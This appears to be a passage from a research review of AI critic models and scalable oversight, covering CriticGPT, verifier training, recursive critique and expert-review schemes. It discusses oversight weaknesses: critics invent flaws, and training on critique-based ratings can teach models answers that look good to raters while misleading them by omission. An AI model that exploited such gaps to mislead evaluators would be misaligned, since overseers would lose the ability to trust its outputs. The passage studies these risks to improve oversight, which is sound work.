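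Two-stage training gave the best results throughout. The study's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over having no critic. Two-stage training beat CTRL by 3.9 points in answers and 9.1 in verdicts. Some of the other verdict scores are weaker than they look. On GSM8K, Retroformer's 77.1 per cent is only 1.4 points higher than a critic would score by approving every answer.

Rewarding verdicts at all mattered more than dividing the training into stages. For the smaller model on MATH, skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second lowered the share of correct answers from 48.6 to 47.6 per cent, while skipping the second stage lowered it to 45.9 per cent.

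The critiques seem to give more useful feedback as well as better verdicts. When Xi and colleagues supplied the true verdict, so that the critic only had to give feedback, their method scored 63.1 per cent on MATH and CTRL scored 57.6. But supplying the true verdict raised their method's score by 4.7 points, compared with only 3.7 for CTRL, so the critic's wrong verdicts were still lowering its score.

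The trained critic's good judgement also carried over poorly to harder questions. The 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. Only 21 per cent of the answers were right, so a critic would have scored 21 per cent by approving them all and 79 per cent by rejecting them all. The trained critic scored 46.6 per cent, and critics trained in other ways scored 21 to 23 per cent.

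The method doesn't check whether the stated flaw is real. A critic that invents a flaw in a wrong answer still earns the verdict reward, and if the objection makes the other model start again and succeed, the critic also earns the correction reward. The results therefore show better verdicts and more useful feedback, but not necessarily more accurate explanations.

### CriticGPT and the cost of finding more bugs

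Critics invented flaws before anyone used meta-verifiers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic that OpenAI trained on human comparisons of code critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, most of it written by ChatGPT, and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train a reward model. Because the raters knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had missed it. A critic trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

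On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques over 80 per cent of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did.

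Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that did not exist. OpenAI's researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. In a hypothetical example, one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.5 and criticises five. The first wins by 2.2 to 2.0 if the bonus is 0.1 per passage, but the second wins by 3.0 to 2.6 if the bonus is 0.3.

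Adjusting the bonus moves the critic along the trade-off but doesn't remove it. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training other models, and they said the rate of invented and trivial bugs was still quite high. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments, and their critiques had a better balance than CriticGPT achieved alone at any setting.

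In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated such answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, since the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The 24 per cent figure also means that about three quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious flaw, though some may have identified real but minor ones.

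CriticGPT's training already discouraged invention, because OpenAI told the raters to favour accurate critiques. But raters weighed a false claim against everything else in the critique, so a long critique with one false claim could still win. DeepSeekMath-V2's training scores the explanation separately and makes the whole reward depend on that score. Its automatic labelling also uses many analyses to catch more flaws, then the meta-verifier to remove the invented ones. That could improve the trade-off between catching real flaws and avoiding invented ones, but Shao and colleagues don't report how many real flaws the filter discards or how many invented ones it lets through.

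### Better critiques, better verdicts or a smaller gap

Training, like using a larger model, can improve critiques without narrowing the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. To see whether the gap narrows, researchers have to measure both abilities on the same answers before and after training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this.

The critics compared two responses, explained which was better and gave a verdict. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is better because it is sympathetic, but a critic chooses it because it uses bullet points. One version of the training rewarded every correct verdict. The other also required a checking model to find that the critic's explanation contained the main reason given in a reference explanation. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-14B on three tests. The last column,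 calculated from the other two, is the share of all comparisons in which the verdict was right but the explanation was not.

| Test | Training | Verdict right | Verdict and explanation right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | None | 74.1 | 44.5 | 29.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | Verdict only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 35.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Explanation checked | 76.3 | 54.0 | 22.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | None | 87.9 | 70.2 | 17.7 |
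| RewardBench 2 | Verdict only | 88.1 | 62.5 | 25.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Explanation checked | 92.0 | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| PPE-Preference | None | 65.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| PPE-Preference | Verdict only | 65.7 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| PPE-Preference | Explanation checked | 65.7 | 48.1 | 17.6 |

Verdict-only training slightly improved the verdicts on every test but made explanations worse and widened the gap. Training that checked the explanations narrowed the gap without making the verdicts worse. In a smaller 8-billion-parameter model, verdict-only training widened the gap on two of the three tests, and checking explanations narrowed it on all three, though by less than a point on RewardBench 2.

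Part of this improvement may come from learning to explain things the way Gemini 3 Pro does, since that model wrote most of the reference explanations and also graded the results. Only 5.6 per cent of its own correct HelpSteer3 verdicts were counted as wrongly explained, the lowest rate of any model. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid explanations, but point out that strong models from other companies also did well. GPT-5 with reasoning, for example, had a rate of 11.7 per cent.

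DeepSeekMath-V2 also narrowed the difference, judging by its meta-verifier's marks, since its explanations improved while its verdicts did not. One would expect this if the verifier had already detected some flaws without stating them. But it also learned from experts' grades of its analyses, which may have made it better at finding flaws. The two-stage study found better verdicts but didn't measure whether the explanations were true. CriticGPT wrote better critiques, but its researchers didn't compare them with the same model's verdicts. None of these studies repeated the 2022 test, so it is still unknown whether such training would close the CD gap.

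## What the gaps mean for oversight that relies on critiques

A critic that leaves flaws unstated does little harm to people who can judge the answer without its help, but Saunders and colleagues were concerned with people who can't. If developers train a model on those people's ratings, the flaws that the critic leaves out may become more common in the model's answers.

### The argument from 2022

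Saunders and colleagues call their discussion of this problem "highly speculative". Their argument has five steps:

1. On some hard tasks, people cannot tell good answers from bad by themselves, but they can when they read critiques.
2. On those tasks, a flaw lowers an answer's rating only if the critic states it.
3. The model can write some good answers, but its critiques do not always explain why a worse answer is worse.
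4. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever people rate highly.
5. Training therefore does not discourage the unstated flaws, and the model learns to write answers that look good to people but are not.

They assume the first step for the sake of argument. The last step needs the further assumption that a subtle flaw makes an answer more attractive or easier to write, as when a confident false claim replaces an honest admission of doubt. Otherwise, training won't favor the flawed answer over a sound one that people rate the same.

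A critic doesn't have to name every flaw, but it has to name each kind often enough that answers with that flaw get lower ratings on average than honest ones. Suppose people rate an honest answer 6 out of 7, and an overconfident one 7 if the critic says nothing and 2 if the critic names the false claim. If the critic names it with probability *q*, the overconfident answer averages 7 − 5*q*, which is more than 6 whenever *q* is below 0.2. A critic that names 90 per cent of factual errors and 5 per cent of misleading omissions may do well on average, while training on the ratings teaches the model to mislead by omission.

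The 2022 experiment offers weak evidence of this problem. When the researchers selected summaries by the helpfulness and severity of their critiques, choosing from four worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four. The results were noisy, but we would expect this pattern from an imperfect standard, because a larger set is more likely to include a poor answer that the standard rates highly.

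### What each gap puts at risk

The third step describes a negative GC gap, in which the model can write better answers than it can defend with critiques. It could learn to write those answers consistently from true labels, but it may never do so from ratings based on critiques, because nobody can explain to the raters what is wrong with the alternatives. Saunders and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic until critiquing is at least as good as generation.

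The measured GC gaps were positive on almost every task, but this offers only limited reassurance. The gap is positive in this test whenever choosing answers by their critiques beats choosing at random, so a critic that named only one flaw in 20 could pass. The argument is also about the best answers the model could learn to write, which the test doesn't measure.

Closing the CD gap would achieve more, because the model could then explain to people what is wrong with every answer it recognises as poor, and people could easily notice misleading answers. Saunders and colleagues think this could be a substantial step towards technical alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

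A model with no CD gap could explain every flaw it detects and still detect very few. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the model's verdicts are accurate, and on the hardest tasks nobody has the true labels needed to check. One workaround, which Saunders and colleagues take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is to have experts supply the true labels while less knowledgeable people act as the supervisors who depend on critiques.

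### Training on verdicts instead

If a model's verdicts are better than its critiques, a developer could ignore the critiques and train the model to earn good scores from the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues give three reasons this might be a mistake.

A discriminator learns from people's labels, and people make mistakes. If they regularly approve a certain kind of misleading answer, the discriminator will learn to approve it too, and a model trained on its scores will produce more of it. This could happen even if the model itself can detect that such answers are misleading. Critiques let people label whether a stated flaw is real, which is easier. This helps mainly with systematic mistakes, since random ones tend to cancel out over many examples.

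A critic might also reveal a flaw that no labeler knew about. Suppose nobody has discovered a security vulnerability that is common in computer code. No label marks the vulnerable code as flawed, so the discriminator isn't trained to penalise it. But a model that has learned which objections people confirm might predict that they would confirm an objection to this code, and a critic could then point out the vulnerability. In this case, critiquing would outperform discrimination. As Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, there may be other vulnerabilities that the critic can't explain. Correct labels would be better than critiques, but they may be impossible to get.

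Their third reason applies even when the discriminator seems excellent. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in 2022 that developers should train systems to follow steps people can understand, rather than train them directly on outcomes. The outcomes of long projects are expensive or slow to observe, so developers will be tempted to substitute measures that are easier to collect, and they will know little about how the resulting system behaves in new situations. This is a reason to accept a somewhat weaker training signal if people can inspect it, but it doesn't establish how much weaker the signal can be.

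### What imperfect critiques did for labelers

A person who checks critiques can benefit from them even when some are wrong and many flaws go unmentioned. Saunders and colleagues tested this by asking labelers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the largest model, sorted by its helpfulness scores, and could adopt or edit any. The summaries came from the model, people writing honestly, and people who planted a flaw.

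The planted flaws provide the best test because, without them, labelers who accepted persuasive but false critiques would have seemed to find more flaws. The person who wrote each misleading summary described the planted flaw, checked whether other labelers had found it, and judged whether their critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
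| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid critiques barely fell, but labelers wrote more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

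With assistance, labelers also found flaws in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent without it, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, labelers spent about 6.3 minutes per answer whether they saw eight critiques or none.

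People can judge the task without help, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about the argument's first step. It also measured how many flaws people found, whereas training often depends on choosing between answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help people make such choices, treating the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques improved the choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

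Later results are also mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. The kinds of assistance tested gave no overall advantage. The model was already very accurate, so people had little room to improve on it. A greater difference in ability may make oversight even harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that compared four oversight games. Debate, in which opponents argue before a judge, had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

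### Choosing the honest answer without a person

The results for misleading summaries were less encouraging when no person checked the critiques. The helpfulness scores of the model's critiques never distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones as well as its critiqueability score did.

Saunders and colleagues meant this to test a simple form of debate. One model answers, a second criticises the answer, and a person accepts it only if the critique is unhelpful. Here, the helpfulness score was used in place of the person's judgement. They concluded that, on this task, training a model through such debates would probably work less well than training it directly on people's judgements of its answers.

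The result weakens the case against training on verdicts. Unaided labelers found only about a quarter of the planted flaws, but a discriminator trained on data from the same pool of people picked out the honest answers better than the critiques did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that these labelers' mistakes may have come mostly from occasional carelessness, which a discriminator can average out. Critiques might do better on tasks that mislead people in the same way each time, or with a score that measures severity instead of helpfulness. The researchers also don't take the result to mean that debate will fail with larger models.

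### Critiques of critiques

If critiques of hard answers become hard to judge themselves, another model could criticise the critiques, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier does. Saunders and colleagues connect this idea with the theory of computational complexity, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve. They compare a person to a checker *V* with limited time, and a model to a searcher with unlimited time. For a question *q*, the system looks for an answer *a* that no critique *c* can discredit:

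$$\exists a \; \forall c : \; V(q, a, c) = \text{"critique not valid"}$$

Each round of criticism adds another "for all" or "there exists", and in theory lets the same checker supervise harder problems. But the theory assumes a critic that finds a valid critique whenever one exists. Real critics often miss valid critiques, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each round of critique is easier than the one before in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They used "critique" more loosely than is usual in this field. A participant read two people's answers to a question, with their reasoning, then compared the answers and gave their own. At the second level, another participant also read two such comparisons, and so on.

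On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for people working alone to 83 at the first level, 91 at the second and 94 at the third. But each level draws on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the second level with a majority vote among first-level critiques that took similar effort. The second level was ahead by 0 to 4 points on five tests of 64 questions each, where one question is worth 1.6 points. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from voting.

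The researchers then used harder questions, on which models outperformed the participants. In mathematics, participants scored 44 per cent on their own and 69 per cent after reading answers from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, which itself scored 63 per cent. Adding the model's critiques raised the participants' score to 70 per cent, but adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66. Critiques of critiques also lowered accuracy in two of the other three combinations of model and subject.

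When models did all the work, their critiques usually did not improve on their first answers. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters gave the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time after reading two right answers, but 1.1 per cent of the time after reading two wrong ones. Higher levels of critique were no better at correcting an error that the earlier answers shared. Questions that produce two wrong answers are harder than average, which explains some of the difference. Even so, more levels seem to help mainly where the earlier answers disagree, whereas the 2022 argument concerns flaws that nobody has pointed out.

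### Critics that only prompt a revision

Another approach requires less of the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer and the stronger model revises it. The critic can point out that a condition seems to be missing or that a special case needs checking, without identifying the flaw. This approach assumes that the stronger model can find the flaw from such a hint.

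Jin and colleagues first tried this without any training. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. With comments from a small version of Microsoft's Phi-4, the full model's success rate rose from 84 to 90 per cent on difficult science questions, and from 78 to 91 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

It is unclear how much of this came from the critiques, because the researchers did not have the model revise its answers without one. They did reuse the worst critiques, choosing where possible one that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. With these critiques, success on the science questions fell to 83 per cent, slightly below the rate with no critique. On IFEval, it still reached 88 per cent, so most of the gain there may have come from the second attempt.

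They then trained the stronger model to answer as it would if it could see a good critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7 but ended at 39.3.

The training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance. Checking correctness requires true labels, which people don't have on the tasks that motivated the method. Without them, a developer would need another way to tell which critiques had helped and which had misled.

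### Benchmarks scored by surviving critiques

Marro and colleagues use no answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic makes a criticism of it that a judge upholds. Each model writes questions and answers them, and a question counts only if its writer's answer survives criticism by every other model. The other models then answer the question, and the model that wrote it accepts or criticises each answer. The two models may debate a criticism before a panel of models votes on it, and people decide if the vote is not unanimous.

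Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 mathematics questions. The resulting ranking of the models by their answers agreed well with their scores on three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). The ranking hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight, replaced the people who judged disputed critiques. This stability is some of the best evidence for the first step of the 2022 argument, because GPT-3.5 could judge specific objections to answers that it could not have written.

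The method depends on some critic finding a checkable flaw if there is one. Marro and colleagues estimated how often this fails by looking for surviving answers that contradict each other, because at least one of any such pair must be wrong. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2 per cent) were incompatible. The rate was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs involving GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4 per cent between the strongest models. They took this as a sign that critics miss fewer flaws as models improve. But two strong models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the true rate of missed errors could be higher.

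Marro and colleagues also scored the models as critics, treating GPT-5.4's judgments as correct. The critics agreed with GPT-5.4 88 to 96 per cent of the time, even though the share of right answers ranged from 16 to 99 per cent. Kong and colleagues got a much less favourable result on advanced proofs, where GPT-5.5 rejected only about three quarters of the flawed ones. But the tasks differ, and Marro and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered without an upheld objection.

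### Saving experts' time

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, published in October, let experts make the final decision and use critiques to reduce their workload. A research project might produce many invalid proofs for every valid one. Nie and colleagues want to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while losing very few valid ones. If *p* is the share of proofs that are valid, *t* the share of invalid proofs rejected, and *f* the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected, then the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one that remains is

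$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

The OSVerify method separates finding errors from checking them. One model reads the whole solution and then smaller and smaller parts of it, proposing as many errors as it can. A second model, given the full solution, judges whether each proposed error is false, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the second model is confident enough that at least one error is serious.

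Oversight that uses critiques relies on errors being easier to check than to find. gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions to research-level problems and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors. The two figures cover different sets of items, so the comparison is rough.

On these problems, OSVerify rejected 58 per cent of invalid solutions while losing at most 5 per cent of valid ones. Voting on the whole solution rejected 36 per cent under the same limit. If one solution in 20 were valid, an expert would have to read about 9 solutions for each valid one with OSVerify, compared with 14 with voting. Nie and colleagues report that, across their tests, OSVerify reduced reviews of invalid solutions by 46 per cent on average compared with voting, and by 57 per cent after they trained the second model. They chose the cut-offs using the same solutions on which they reported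 the results, so someone who has to fix a cut-off in advance may lose more valid solutions than intended.

A more realistic trial of the method on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI found errors in all of them. Experts confirmed the errors, but the main conclusions held after revision.

An unfound flaw is handled differently here than in the 2022 argument. If the first model doesn't point out the error, the solution goes to an expert, who may still notice it. The critic's failure wastes the expert's time but doesn't by itself make the solution count as correct. This safeguard requires experts who can judge a solution without help, and the first step of the 2022 argument assumes that people can't.

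### Correction needs something to flag the error

Nie and colleagues cite the finding that models often can't locate errors they can correct as support for separating the two jobs. That finding might also seem to make weak critiques less of a problem, since perhaps it doesn't matter whether a model can explain its mistakes if it can repair them.

But in the experiments where correction worked best, the models had already received the missing information from outside. Annotators gave PaLM 2 the location of the error, and the models of Samanta and colleagues received a verdict from an answer key. In ordinary use, the model doesn't try to correct a flaw unless a person, program or critic flags it. Suppose 40 of 100 flawed answers are flagged and the model repairs 90 per cent of those, or 36. Repairing all 40 would add only 4 repairs, while flagging 60 answers would add 18 at the same repair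 rate.

Asking for a correction every time isn't safe either, because models also change right answers to wrong ones. On a task that people can't judge, a correction without a reason leaves the supervisor with two answers and no basis for choosing between them. With a critique, the supervisor would at least know what the new version is supposed to fix.

A discriminator's verdict can be useful even without an explanation. If the discriminator reliably detects flaws that the critic can't name, its warnings could trigger another attempt by the model. But relying on those warnings brings back the problem of mistaken labels.

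### Flaws that cannot be put into words

All these proposals except the weak critics eventually require someone to state a flaw. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach does not address flaws that a model can't put into words, which they say may be a core difficulty of the alignment problem. They add that the CD gap could remain large even after much work on assistance.

Some flaws may only seem inexpressible. A model that suspects a logic puzzle's solution is wrong, but doesn't know which clause fails, could find the clause by checking each one. More search of the kind Nie and colleagues use would help in that case. It would not help if the model's verdict rests on many faint signs, none of which is a flaw by itself. It also would not help where stating the problem is as hard as solving it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change, which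 raises complex economic questions that may require predicting the effects of climate change.

Marro and colleagues' rules partly address this by letting a critic object that an answer is too obscure to check, provided the critic identifies a particular gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim without an argument. The answer then fails even though nobody has shown that it is wrong. This discourages models from hiding flaws in unclear writing, but it doesn't help when an answer is clear and has a flaw that no critic can describe.
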